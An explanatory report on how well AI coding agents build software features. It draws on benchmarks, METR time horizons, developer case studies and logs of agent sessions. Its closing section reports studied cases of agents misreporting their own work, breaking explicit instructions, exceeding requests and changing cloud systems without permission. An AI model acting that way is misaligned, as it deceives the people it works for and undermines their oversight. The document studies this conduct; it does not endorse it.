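# Can AI Models Build Working Software Features on Their Own, and What Does It Mean for Programmers?

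## What building a feature from start to finish involves

A coding agent is a language model that can read and edit a software project's files, run commands and tests, and repeat these steps until it judges the task done. Well-known examples are Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Programmers use agents to find bugs, understand unfamiliar code and build features. A feature is behaviour that a user can see and use, such as a search box or a small browser extension. An agent builds a feature end to end when someone asks for it in ordinary language and the feature goes into use without anyone typing code.

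Even if agents can build features, an employer may not be able to hand a programmer's work over to them, because writing code fills only part of a programmer's week. *Time Warp* (Kumar, Goel and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 484 developers at Microsoft in mid-2024 and found that coding took about 11% of their working time, slightly less than meetings and other communication. Debugging, or finding the cause of a fault, took 9%, designing new systems 6% and reviewing colleagues' code 5%. Only 8% of the developers invited responded, and a security drive at the company may have skewed how they spent their time. The 21 developers in *Developers' Experience with Generative AI Beyond Productivity Assessment* (2026) reported spending 29% of their time writing code, 17% in meetings, 14% debugging and 10% running tests. Both sets of figures are developers' own estimates, made against different lists of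 activities, so the gap between 11% and 29% is weak evidence of a real difference. In both groups, writing code took well under half the week. An agent that also debugs and runs tests would cover more of it, since those activities and writing code together took 53% of the time in the smaller study.

### The life of an export button

Suppose a web application shows a company's orders in a table, and a user asks for a button that saves the table as a file. The request leaves open whether the file should be a spreadsheet or plain text with commas between the columns, whether it should contain every order or only the ones left after the user has filtered them, and whether every employee may download customers' addresses. If nobody answers these questions, whoever writes the code will guess.

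Requests this vague are common. For OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), 93 professional developers checked 1,699 programming tasks taken from problem reports in public projects and flagged 38.3% as underspecified. That count errs on the high side because a task was flagged if even one of its three reviewers objected. People also work out what they want by looking at a first attempt. In *FEATUREARC*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined logs from code editors at the Chinese technology company Tencent and found that users followed up in 44% of episodes. The first follow-up added a constraint in 30% of those cases and clarified the requirement in another 20%.

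The next job is to find where the button belongs. A project's code is kept in a repository. GitHub, a site where programmers store and review code, compares a repository in its glossary to a project's folder, which holds all the files and the history of every change to them. Somebody has to find the file that draws the table and the code that fetches the orders. If the application already exports invoices, somebody should find that code too, because the new button can reuse it. Reading existing code is a large part of the work even when an agent writes the new code. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 recorded sessions between open-source developers and coding agents. The most common specific request was for help understanding existing code (18% of prompts), ahead of requests for new code (12%).

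The programmer then writes the code on a branch, a parallel copy where mistakes do not affect the live version, and saves the work periodically as commits. A simple export button might need a few dozen lines. Features in established projects often need more. In the project histories that Wang and colleagues used, the median step in a feature's growth changed 426 lines of program code and 416 lines of tests.

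An automated test is a short program that runs part of the application and compares the result with the expected one. A new feature has to satisfy two sets of tests. Researchers call the first set fail-to-pass tests, because they fail before the change and must pass afterwards. For example, a test might press the export button on a table of three orders and check that the file has a heading and three rows. It fails before the change because there is no button. The second set, pass-to-pass tests, succeed before the change and must keep succeeding. A test that the table still sorts by date, for example, would detect that adding the button had broken the sorting. Many projects rerun their tests automatically on every commit, a practice called continuous integration.

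Tests check only what their author thought of. If a customer's address contains a comma, a careless export will split it across two columns, but a test that uses only three short names will still pass. Tests can also reject good code. OpenAI describes a task from scikit-learn, a library for machine learning, where the reported problem was that the library ignored one of a function's settings. To pass the test, a solution had to display a particular warning, word for word, but the wording came from a later discussion that the agent could not see. The test was also a hidden test, which means the agent could not look at it while working. Hiding tests stops an agent from shaping its code to fit them, but it also means that a sensible solution can fail.

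When the programmer is satisfied, they open a pull request, a proposed change to the repository. Other people read it, comment, and approve it or ask for changes. A maintainer, someone responsible for the project, decides whether to merge the change, which means accepting it into the main version. A project can also require every change to pass its tests and receive an approving review before it is merged.

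AI systems now help review code too, though how much of the review they take over varies. In Anthropic's *AI in the PR review loop*, an automated reviewer's findings neither approve nor block a change, and a person who owns that part of the code must still approve it. Anthropic's *The AI-Native SDLC playbook* gives AI a larger role, with layers of review by agents and human review only for regulated and critical code.

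After merging the code, the team still has to release it before users see the button. A team may hold back a release for reasons unrelated to whether the code runs. The software developer Simon Willison reported in July 2026 that the Claude Code team gives new features to Anthropic's own staff first and releases only those that the staff keep using.

After release, the team fixes problems that users report. A customer in Germany may complain that the whole table appears in one column, because spreadsheet programs with German settings separate columns at semicolons and the file uses commas. The team can correct the code or revert the change, which means undoing the merge. Users also ask for additions. The finance department asks for a choice of dates, and later for a copy by email every month. Each addition builds on the earlier code, including any mistakes nobody has noticed.

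### How an agent works through the steps

A language model only produces text. To change a file, it needs a harness, which is the set of tools, instructions, checks and feedback around the model that lets it work on a codebase. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, explains how the harness and the model interact in Codex. In Bolin's example, a user asks for an architecture diagram in the project's README, the text file that introduces a project to newcomers. The harness sends the model this request, along with a list of the tools it may use and a description of the folder it is working in. The model replies with a tool call, here a request to run a command that prints the README. The harness runs the command, adds the output to the end of the prompt and sends the full prompt back. The model then either makes another tool call or writes a message to the user. The cycle repeats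 until it writes a message without calling any more tools. In the example, the model writes that the diagram has been added. The user replies that something is missing from it, and a new round begins with the entire earlier conversation in the prompt.

For the export button, the model might ask to search for the code that draws the table, open two or three files, make an edit and run the tests, then read an error message, request another edit and run the tests again. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes this as gathering context, taking action and verifying results. Baumann and colleagues found roughly that order in recorded sessions, with agents mostly reading and searching at first and turning to editing and building the program later. The median round in Claude Code lasted about 20 seconds, though one in a thousand ran for 55 minutes or longer.

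Every tool call adds to the prompt, and a model can process only a limited amount of text at once. When the prompt nears that limit, the harness replaces the conversation with a shorter summary. Anthropic warns that the summary may omit detailed instructions from early in the conversation. For example, it could drop an instruction to leave customers' phone numbers out of the file, possibly without any warning.

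Unless someone has added a further check, the model also determines when the loop ends, which happens when it stops calling tools, whether or not the feature works. Anthropic's *Loop engineering* gives the example of adding a "like" button. The agent reads the code, edits it, runs the tests and returns the result, which the person then checks.

Earlier assistants did much less. GitHub Copilot, which appeared in 2021, suggested how the code on the screen might continue, and the programmer accepted or rejected each suggestion. Such a suggestion could have filled in the body of the export function once a programmer had opened the right file and begun to type, but the programmer still had to find the file, run the program and work out why it failed. Chat assistants came next and wrote longer passages, which the programmer had to copy into place. With an agent, the person typically reviews a finished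 set of changes or a pull request, according to the survey *Coding Agents*.

### How much the person tells the agent

Even if an agent runs the whole loop, a person may do a great deal or very little when something goes wrong. Wang and colleagues, who built the FeatureArc benchmark for features that grow in stages, distinguish four levels of delegation by what the user tells the agent when a stage fails. A stage might fail, for example, because the first version of the export splits addresses at the comma.

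| Level | What the user tells the agent | Example |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | How to fix the failure | "Put quotation marks around any cell that contains a comma." |
| L2 | Which behaviour is wrong | "Addresses with a comma spill into the next column." |
| L3 | Only whether the stage passed | "The export did not pass." |
| L4 | Nothing but the next request | "Now let users choose a range of dates." |

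At L1 the user has already found the fault, understood it and chosen the fix, which is most of what a programmer does when debugging. At L2 the agent has to work out the cause. At L3 it is told that a fault exists and has to find it. At L4 it gets no hint that anything is wrong, and it will add the date range to an export that still mangles addresses unless it rechecks its earlier work.

The levels describe the feedback an agent gets about failures, not how carefully the user wrote the original request, so a long, exact specification with no feedback afterward is still L4. FeatureArc gives agents such specifications, including function names and the text of error messages, so a low score there cannot simply be blamed on vague instructions.

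Users give agents plenty of feedback in real sessions. Baumann and colleagues found that Claude Code users interrupted the agent or pushed back against its output on about half of all prompts, while the agent stopped to ask a clarifying question in only about 3% of rounds. In one session, the user pointed out a data field the agent had overlooked, which comes close to L1. In another, the agent reported a successful fix and the user sent back a screenshot of the feature still broken, which is L2.

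### Who wrote it, whether it works, and who was needed

Someone who says that an AI built the export button may mean that the AI wrote all the code, that the code works, or that no programmer was needed. People often switch between these claims, though each needs different evidence.

Authorship, in the sense of who typed the code, is the easiest to establish, since software can log where each line came from. Baumann and colleagues call a session vibe coding when the agent wrote at least 99% of the committed lines. Such sessions made up 41% of their sample, a share that grew over the months they observed. The percentage may not hold for programmers at large, because the sample covers only open-source developers who chose to publish their logs, and about 16% of the sessions come from the repository of the company that makes the logging tool. Companies publish similar figures about themselves.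 Jason Clinton, in *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle*, puts Claude's share of the code merged at Anthropic at about 80%, and InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) gives roughly 90% for Claude Code itself.

Showing that the code works requires tests, preferably ones the agent neither wrote nor saw, and then use by real people, including some whose addresses contain commas. An agent's report that all tests pass is evidence only about what those tests check. The export button's problem with commas would be the same no matter how much of the code a person wrote.

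The claim that no programmer was needed is the hardest to support, because a line count doesn't measure anything people did besides typing. Users in the vibe-coding sessions pushed back about as often as users who wrote part of the code themselves. Clinton says Anthropic's engineers set the intent and own final approval. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and found that people typically made most of the decisions about what to do, while Claude made most of the decisions about how to do it.

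Whether the person involved had to be a programmer is a separate question. Choosing the columns for the export requires knowledge of the orders but not of code. But if the button loads the entire order history into memory and crashes the application on a busy afternoon, a user will see only that the page has frozen. Finding the cause requires someone who can read the code, or an agent that can diagnose the problem without being told where to look.

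## Small programs and single features built from a description

A browser extension is a small program that adds a feature to a web browser such as Chrome, for example an extra button on one website. Several people have published accounts of getting a working extension from a language model while writing little or none of the code.

*Write code in unfamiliar territory with AI* (Turner, 2025) describes a browser extension that adds a button to bioRxiv, a site where biologists post papers before peer review, for sharing a paper on the social network Bluesky. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic has since replaced several times, wrote the extension in January 2025, and the whole job took about five minutes. Turner programs regularly but had written very little JavaScript, the language that extensions use, and had never made an extension.

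*What I Learned Building a Chrome Extension with AI* describes a longer job. In October 2025, the maker of Sketchplanations, a website of explanatory drawings, asked ChatGPT for an extension that shows one of the drawings in each new browser tab. ChatGPT produced a working first draft in about three minutes, but the finished extension took about a week. The maker is not a developer but has written code since their teens and worked alongside developers for 15 years. They spent much of the week testing new versions and asking for layout corrections. When one change broke the extension and the AI could not undo it, they went back to an earlier copy. They also handled the release in Chrome's extension store, which involved far more than uploading a file.

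Younis, in *I Built a Chrome Extension in 2 Days*, used a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, released in early 2026, to build Toolflow, an extension that opens a group of websites with one click. Claude wrote every file in two days, and Younis spent a third day on a demonstration video, a web page and the launch. Younis decided how the extension should behave, often in detail. For example, when a user pastes in a web address, Toolflow looks up the page's name and description, fills in only the empty boxes, and shows no error if the lookup fails.

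In *AI tutorial*, meryam describes making a note-taking extension with Claude in a few hours, some time before 2026. Claude wrote the first version, but meryam wrote most of the code for later features, so Claude did not build the whole extension on its own.

The older timings are out of date because models have improved a great deal, but the job done with the newest of the four models was not the fastest. The Bluesky button does one thing, while the Sketchplanations extension has themes, a dark mode, settings, and messages for when the internet connection fails. Makers who wanted more behaviour had more to decide and test.

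### Making the Bluesky button

Turner gave Claude a screenshot of a bioRxiv page with its existing button for sharing on X, and a link to Bluesky's instructions for making buttons that open a new post. Together, these showed where the new button should go and what it should do.

An extension is a folder of files that must include a manifest. The manifest lists the extension's name and version, the scripts Chrome should run, the websites to run them on, and any permissions the extension needs. A permission lets an extension do something it otherwise couldn't, such as save a file to the user's computer. The Bluesky button needed no special permissions. It also never handled passwords, because it only opened a draft post on Bluesky, where the user was already signed in.

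A script that Chrome runs inside the bioRxiv page makes the visible change. Such a script has to find the row of sharing buttons, read the paper's title and web address, build a link that opens a Bluesky post containing them, and add a button with that link.

Developers can test an unfinished Chrome extension by choosing "Load unpacked" on the browser's extensions page and selecting the extension's folder. When Turner tried to install the button, Chrome rejected the manifest because of its formatting. Manifests use a strict format called JSON, in which a single missing comma can make the file unreadable. Turner sent Claude a screenshot of the error, which counts as L2 feedback, and Claude corrected the file with little further prompting. Turner then confirmed that the button appeared on the page and that clicking it opened a Bluesky post.

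A typing error also left meryam with an invalid manifest, which Claude fixed by rewriting the file. It was harder to find out why a feature that requested reading recommendations from Google's Gemini model kept failing. At Claude's suggestion, meryam installed a tool for testing such requests, tried different prompts, and eventually traced the failure to permissions missing from the manifest. Here a person did much of the diagnosis, as at L1.

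### Why extensions suit agents

Extensions are small. Toolflow, for example, has three core files besides its manifest and uses no outside libraries, so a model can read the whole program at once. By contrast, an agent adding a button to an established application first has to search the code for the right place to add it.

These small programs are also self-contained, so a mistake in the Bluesky button doesn't affect bioRxiv. The Sketchplanations extension lost some of this advantage when its maker decided it needed a dedicated source of drawings on the Sketchplanations website. The maker then had to manage two sets of code that depended on each other.

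A person can often see whether an extension works. Turner could check the Bluesky button without needing to know JavaScript, but warned that checking could be harder in other unfamiliar settings. Turner also ruled out using AI for code that Turner could not verify. Some faults don't show on the screen. The maker of Sketchplanations made a habit of asking the AI to review each feature before saving it, even when everything seemed to work. The reviews regularly found leftover code and sometimes led to important security changes.

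These accounts cannot show how often such attempts succeed. People whose extensions never worked have less reason to write about them, and nobody knows how many such people there are. The makers also chose their own projects and decided when the result was good enough. Younis sells Toolflow, so that article is partly an advertisement. At least three of the four makers had some experience with code, which may have helped them describe what they wanted or recognise a fault. Estimating a success rate requires a fixed set of tasks and a count of the failures.

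### Rebuilding features that researchers removed

In *FeatureBench*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made a set of tasks by removing features from real software projects and asking agents to put them back. They start with a project whose tests all pass and choose a test file that covers one feature. They run those tests, along with a sample of the project's other tests, and record which functions (named blocks of code that each do a particular job) call which others. A language model identifies the functions that the chosen file is meant to test. A program then follows the recorded calls from those functions, removes the functions that only the feature uses, and keeps any that the other tests also need.

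For the export button, this would remove the code that writes the file but keep the code that fetches the orders, because the table on the screen also uses it. Zhou and colleagues then check that the tests for the feature fail, that the other tests still pass, and that restoring the removed code makes them all pass. The agent receives the incomplete project and a description of the missing feature, but not the tests. In a smaller group of tasks, it has to write the feature from scratch with no surrounding code.

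The benchmark has 200 tasks from 24 Python projects. When a task adds a feature to an existing project, the original solution averages 790 lines across about 16 files. Solutions in SWE-bench, a widely used benchmark made up mostly of bug fixes, average 33 lines in one or two files.

In July 2026, Wang, Zhang and colleagues ran newer models on the same tasks. Their paper, *CodeSpec* (2026), also introduces a method of the same name for keeping an agent to a plan. The table compares some of their results with scores from the benchmark's release in February. OpenHands is a harness, like Claude Code and Codex.

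| Model | Harness or method | Date | Tasks completed, out of 200 | Average share of new-feature tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | OpenHands | February 2026 | 11 (5.5%) | 26.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Code | February 2026 | 22 (11.0%) | 43.3% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex | Codex | February 2026 | 25 (12.5%) | 41.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | OpenHands | July 2026 | 18 (9.0%) | 37.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Claude Code | July 2026 | 23 (11.5%) | 41.1% |
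| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | CodeSpec | July 2026 | 28 (14.0%) | 49.9% |

A task counts as complete only if every test passes, and the average task has about 63 tests for the missing feature. An agent can therefore write most of a feature and get no credit, which is why the last column is so much higher than the one before it. This strict standard is reasonable, since an export button that corrupts some addresses is not finished.

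Claude Opus 4.5 completed 74% of tasks on the human-checked version of SWE-bench. Zhou and colleagues found that it completed 5% of the FeatureBench tasks from projects that appear in both benchmarks, so the choice of projects does not explain the difference. The size of the features probably explains much of it, because agents passed fewer tests on features that needed more code.

Many of Opus 4.5's failures occurred where one file depended on another. The most common error was a reference to a name that the program could not find. In other cases, the model guessed how a function in another file worked instead of opening the file to check. Some of the code ran without crashing but gave the wrong result.

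Zhou and colleagues also showed agents the tests for a random sample of 30 tasks. GPT-5.1-Codex completed 19 of them, up from 6, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro completed 18, up from 3. Both models could evidently write much of the missing code once they could see exactly what it had to do and where it still fell short. Some of the gain may have come from fitting the code to the tests. Even so, the result suggests that an agent does much better when someone has written thorough tests beforehand, which few people who ask for an export button will do.

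### What the benchmark leaves out

FeatureBench makes parts of the job easier than they would be at work. Its task descriptions average about 4,800 words and specify the interface of the new code, meaning the names of its functions, where other code will look for them, and their inputs and outputs. Choosing the interface is part of designing a feature, but if the descriptions left it out, a correct feature could fail because the agent chose a different name from the one in the tests.

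Shayanfar, Gallaba and Hassan (2026), in *Choosing Coding-Agent Benchmarks for Practice*, point out that most FeatureBench tasks even leave an empty outline of the missing functions in the project. With this outline, an agent does not have to work out where the feature belongs or how to divide it into functions. For the export button, someone would already have created an empty function called "export orders", connected it to the table and listed the information it would receive.

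Zhou and colleagues tested how much the interfaces matter by removing them from the same 30 tasks. Gemini 3 Pro fell from 3 completed tasks to 1, and GPT-5.1-Codex from 6 to 5. They describe this as a marked decline, but changes of one or two tasks are too small to show how large the effect is. The experiment also can't show whether the additional failures came from weaker design or from names that didn't match those the tests expect.

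The figure of 790 lines also overstates how much working code an agent has to write. Shayanfar and colleagues found that comments and built-in documentation make up about a third of the lines in the original solutions. An agent can leave most of these out and still pass, so the working code is closer to 500 lines. In their own runs, Claude Opus 4.6 often passed with less code than the original. A maintainer might still reject a solution that passes.

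In other ways, the benchmark is harder than ordinary work, because the agent cannot ask questions and its code has to match the behaviour of a feature somebody else designed.

CodeSpec tries to reduce the errors that occur when a feature spans several files. The agent divides the request into smaller requirements. For each one, it maps the chain of functions from the user's action to the visible result and looks for evidence in the existing code that each link makes sense. CodeSpec turns these chains into automatic checks, some to test that the pieces exist and connect, and others to test that the feature behaves as intended, including in unusual cases. The agent keeps revising its code until the checks pass or it reaches its attempt limit.

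With the same model, CodeSpec completed 28 tasks and Claude Code completed 23. CodeSpec cost an average of 16 cents per task, and Claude Code cost 10 cents. But on a set of 100 FeatureBench tasks, Mini-SWE-Agent, a much simpler harness, completed 24 and CodeSpec completed 17, although CodeSpec passed more of the individual tests.

DeepSeek's results with OpenHands are the better guide to progress. The newer model completed 18 tasks and the older one 11. Neither set of results includes the strongest models of late 2026, such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Those models would probably score higher, but the 14% figure does not show how much higher.

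Shayanfar and colleagues also examined almost 15,000 agent runs on five benchmarks, including FeatureBench. Successful runs more often involved changes confined to a small part of a project, in code that little else depended on. This pattern fits the experience with extensions, though the comparison does not prove that these characteristics caused the success.

### How long a task an agent can complete

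METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of a task by how long it takes a skilled person. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task that the model is expected to complete in half of its attempts. A two-hour horizon refers to two hours of human work, and agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

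METR pays professionals in software and related fields to attempt most of the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs an agent on each task six times and fits a curve to the results. In simplified form, the curve is

P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where P is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs, h is the 50% horizon, and β describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half.

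The same curve gives an 80% horizon, which is always shorter. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) gives METR's figures for GPT-5 (August 2025) as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. These two points imply a β of about 0.8 and roughly a two-thirds chance of completing a one-hour task. The gap was wider for Claude Opus 4.6, whose horizons METR estimated in February 2026 at about 14.5 hours at 50% and one hour at 80%.

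Retrying a failed task does not always work. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Someone who delegates a feature that would take a person that long often cannot tell in advance which group it belongs to, so they need some way to check the result.

METR published its newest measurements in November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that METR found recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of the tasks they can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. If that pace held, the length would grow about tenfold in a year.

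An estimate of this length is much less certain than one of an hour or two. METR needs tasks that a model fails as well as tasks it completes to find the model's 50% point, and until recently it had few that were long enough. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, used 228 tasks, 31 of which would take a person at least eight hours. METR had measured human times for only five of those and estimated the rest.

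In March, after METR had corrected an error in its calculations, Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, put Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours. The 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Understanding AI reported that METR's David Rein called the measurement "extremely noisy". In May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. The November update added much longer tasks, but according to Faisal, most of the human completion times in the new set are also estimates.

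Errors in measuring how long tasks take people affect METR's time horizons more than the trend in them. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a consistent error as large as the usual difference between people changed the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so the growth is better established than any particular time horizon.

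The doublings also don't all represent the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's data in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that two-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally hard for AI. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rose steadily with length, so going from 30 minutes to five hours was a much bigger step than going from three minutes to 30, although both are tenfold increases.

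### Why a long horizon and a low score can both be right

Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of over five hours on METR's tasks in January 2026, but completed only 11% of FeatureBench's tasks. The two results are compatible. Nobody has reported how long FeatureBench's tasks would take a person, but writing several hundred lines of working code across 16 files could easily take more than five hours. METR's tasks are also self-contained, with clear instructions and results that a computer can score.

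Horizons also vary with the type of work. METR (2026) noted in January that they were 40 to 100 times shorter when a model had to operate a computer by looking at the screen, partly because models perceived images poorly. Weak perception may also help explain why the layout of the Sketchplanations extension took so long, since the maker had to check how it looked.

The November update included some tasks without an automatically checkable answer. In one, models had to design tests that METR could use in its own research. METR's staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Adding an export button is very different from designing research, but it also involves choices that no automatic test can settle, such as which columns to include.

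Company data suggest that AI models can do much worse on everyday work than on test tasks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used data from OpenAI and Google on tasks that came up in the companies' own work. Faisal gives Naam's 80% horizons as about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. Extrapolations from METR's chart for the same models were 33 and 41 times as long. The comparison is rough because it relies on extrapolations instead of METR's direct measurements. Naam also acknowledges the objection that some of the companies' tasks may have been impossible.

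METR expects a gap of this kind. It compares the person in its measurements to a new employee or freelancer, who has the instructions but does not know the project. A company's experienced programmers also know the code and remember earlier conversations, and much of what they know isn't written down for an agent to read.

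## What people still decide and correct

Mitchell Hashimoto's *Vibing a Non-Trivial Ghostty Feature* (2025) includes every session he spent building one feature with a coding agent, with notes on what he did between sessions. Hashimoto develops Ghostty, a terminal, which is a window for typing commands to a computer. Ghostty used to open a separate window to announce a new version, and that window once appeared during an OpenAI presentation. In October 2025, Hashimoto replaced it with a small notice inside the terminal that doesn't interrupt anyone. Newer models have since replaced the ones he used, and they may not make some of the same mistakes.

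### Sixteen sessions on one feature

Hashimoto began without AI. Ghostty installs updates through Sparkle, a popular framework for Mac programs, and he read Sparkle's documentation to find out whether it allowed a custom interface. It did, but he would have to rebuild much of the standard one. He had only a vague idea of how the update notice should look, perhaps a small button in the window's title bar.

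In the first session he asked the agent, Amp, to plan the interface without writing any code. He couldn't expect an agent to build what he wanted when he didn't yet know what that was, and small pieces of work are easier to review. He read the plan, then let Amp carry it out. The prototype's spacing and colours were off, but seeing it gave him the idea he had been missing.

It also had a serious fault. The notice disappeared when the terminal used the Mac's standard tabs. Amp tried several times to fix this and failed, and Hashimoto didn't know how to fix it either. He spent the next three sessions having the agent tidy the code. It moved some functions, added documentation, and shifted the update information from the individual window to the application as a whole, where it belonged. He did this partly to make himself understand what the agent had written.

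Hashimoto then returned to the fault with four more prompts. The first only described the symptom, which is L2 feedback. The next told the agent which edges to line up, another proposed a different position for the tab bar, and the last named two layout elements that he thought conflicted. These are close to L1 feedback, and none of them worked. Telling an agent how to fix something helps only if the person has the right diagnosis, and Hashimoto was still researching the problem himself.

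So he decided to put the notice in the bottom right corner, on top of the text, in the window styles with the fault. He needed this version anyway for people who hide the title bar, and the agent built it well from one specific prompt.

For the backend, the code that communicates with Sparkle, Hashimoto wrote a file of unfinished functions with notes on what was missing and asked the agent to complete them. The result worked, but he threw it all away because it mixed up jobs that should have been separate and stored information in the wrong place. He traced the trouble to the view model, the code that holds what the interface is displaying, which was one record with many optional fields. He rewrote it by hand as a set of distinct states, each holding only its own data. A "downloading" state might hold a progress figure, for example, and an "error" state a message. Over several more sessions,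 the agent adapted the rest of the code to the new structure and deleted what was left of the old one.

That first backend worked, so it would have passed any test of the feature's behaviour. Hashimoto rejected it because of how it would affect later work, a judgement he prefers to make himself. In an interview for Zed's *Agentic Engineering in Action* (2025), he called himself "more or less the architect" of the project. He decides how the code is organised and where it keeps its data, and gives the agent that design along with the goal.

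Near the end, the agent wrote simulations of updates that succeeded, failed or found nothing new. Hashimoto ran them and noticed several things to improve. In another session, the agent connected the interface to the backend. He then asked it what he might have missed. It found some real problems and started fixing them, but he had to stop it from pursuing a change he didn't want. After a last review by hand, he merged the feature, and it went out to several thousand people who test early versions of Ghostty.

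The 16 sessions cost $15.98 in model use and took about eight hours of Hashimoto's time over three days. He also wrote a good deal of code himself, usually after each session, so an agent did not build the whole feature. He believes he finished sooner than he would have without the agent, but he had nothing to compare it with.

### How much of the agents' code people keep

Hashimoto is an expert who likes to intervene, and other people might leave more to the agent. Baumann and colleagues had collected a broader sample of almost 18,000 sessions by September 2026. Vibe coding's share of these sessions rose from under 20% in February to more than half in the most recent months. In 25% of all sessions, a person typed every committed line and used the agent for other things, such as explaining code.

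Of all the lines that agents wrote, 59.4% reached a commit. People deleted about 30%, and the agents overwrote most of the remainder. Little of the deleted code came back in another form. Baumann and colleagues examined 100 deletions by hand and found that 92 had left no trace in the commit. A discarded draft can still be useful, though. Hashimoto often throws away everything an agent has written and redoes the work himself, using the draft for ideas.

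The surviving share was 44.3% in the first release of the data, in April. Better models may explain some of the increase since then. But the number of projects more than tripled between the two releases and the mix of agents changed, so the two figures come from different groups of users.

| | Person wrote all committed code | Person and agent both wrote code | Vibe coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of sessions | 25.0% | 33.9% | 41.1% |
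| Agent's lines that reached a commit | not applicable | 55.9% | 65.0% |
| Median model cost per 100 committed lines | $1.33 | $0.92 | $2.71 |
| Median session time per 100 committed lines | 7.6 minutes | 5.5 minutes | 10.7 minutes |
| Security findings introduced per 1,000 lines | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.47 |

Vibe coding appears to cost about three times as much per committed line as shared work. Part of that difference arises because the line count includes lines a person typed, which makes the agent look cheaper in shared work. The session times also leave out any coding the person did before and after the session, and $2.71 is small compared with a programmer's pay for ten minutes. The figures are good evidence that agents use a lot of computation when they write all the code, but weaker evidence that shared work is cheaper overall.

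The security figures come from Semgrep, a program that searches code for patterns known to be dangerous. Baumann and colleagues ran it on each project before and after a commit and counted the new findings. One such pattern is SQL injection, where text that a user types into a form can reach the database as a command. An export button with a search box could easily have this fault and still work correctly for honest users.

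Vibe-coded commits introduced 3.8 times as many Semgrep findings per line as commits written entirely by people. That is still only about one per 2,100 lines, and each finding is a possible fault that somebody has to confirm. The difference may come from the kinds of projects involved, since a web application that handles logins has more places for such faults than a script that renames files. Less careful checking is another plausible cause. It could also explain why people kept more of the agent's code when vibe coding, although the agent may have written better code in those sessions.

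Vibe coders still objected to the agent's output about as often as other users. Objections were most frequent in two kinds of work, one of which was building the visible parts of an application, at 74% of prompts compared with 46% overall. This fits the experience of Hashimoto and of the extension makers, who kept adjusting layouts. Many interruptions came just as the agent finished a plan and was about to act on it, when a correction takes little work because the agent hasn't changed any code.

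The data cover only open-source developers who opted in. They also miss sessions that people abandoned without committing anything, which makes agents look more successful than they were. A language model rated 87.5% of the recorded sessions at 50 or more out of 100 for success, and the average score was 73. If a fifth of all sessions were abandoned and unrecorded, and each of those scored zero, the average would be 59.

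Language models also labelled the objections, and Baumann and colleagues warn against taking such labels at face value. The line counts, costs and Semgrep findings don't depend on those labels.

### How agents depart from what people asked

A user may object because the agent made a mistake, or only because they have thought of something new. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, tried to isolate the cases where the agent had departed from what the developer asked for or meant. They examined 20,574 sessions from 1,639 projects. About a quarter came from the first months of Baumann and colleagues' data, so the two studies are not fully independent.

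A language model, GPT-5.4, listed the episodes in each session where a developer had objected to something. It then rechecked the list and removed nearly half the entries because the conversation did not support them, which left 16,118. Two experts checked 200 of these and judged 93% to be genuine. The model also sorted the episodes into categories, and one episode could belong to several.

| What went wrong | Share of episodes | Example |
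|---|---|---|
| The agent broke an explicit constraint | 38.3% | Asked for a minimal database change, it planned a full migration |
| It misread what the developer meant | 27.0% | Asked for pagination, it built endless scrolling instead of numbered pages |
| It reported its own work inaccurately | 22.6% | It announced a successful upload that had failed |
| It wrote faulty code | 17.8% | The change stopped the program from building |
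| It misdiagnosed the project | 11.6% | It blamed stored temporary files for an error in one source file |
| It went beyond the request | 10.2% | Asked a question about the code, it edited the code |
| It ran a command incorrectly | 2.9% | It used a path that did not exist |

Faulty code ranks only fourth, partly because the method counts only what appears in the conversation and so misses small mistakes that developers fix without comment. But the ranking also means that much of the friction people voice isn't about whether the agent can program.

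In nearly three quarters of the cases where an agent broke a constraint, Tang and colleagues found no better explanation than that it had failed to follow a clear instruction. Some of these instructions were about how the agent communicated, such as not asking for confirmation. Others mattered a great deal, and a few agents changed a company's cloud systems without permission. In 44% of the cases where an agent misread the developer's intention, the developer had left a gap in the request and the agent had filled it with something reasonable but wrong.

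The false reports are a problem for anyone who wants to check less of the agent's work. A person who delegates the export button might read only the agent's closing message, and if the agent wrongly says there that the file contains no phone numbers, that person will miss the mistake. More than a quarter of the false reports overlapped with a broken constraint.

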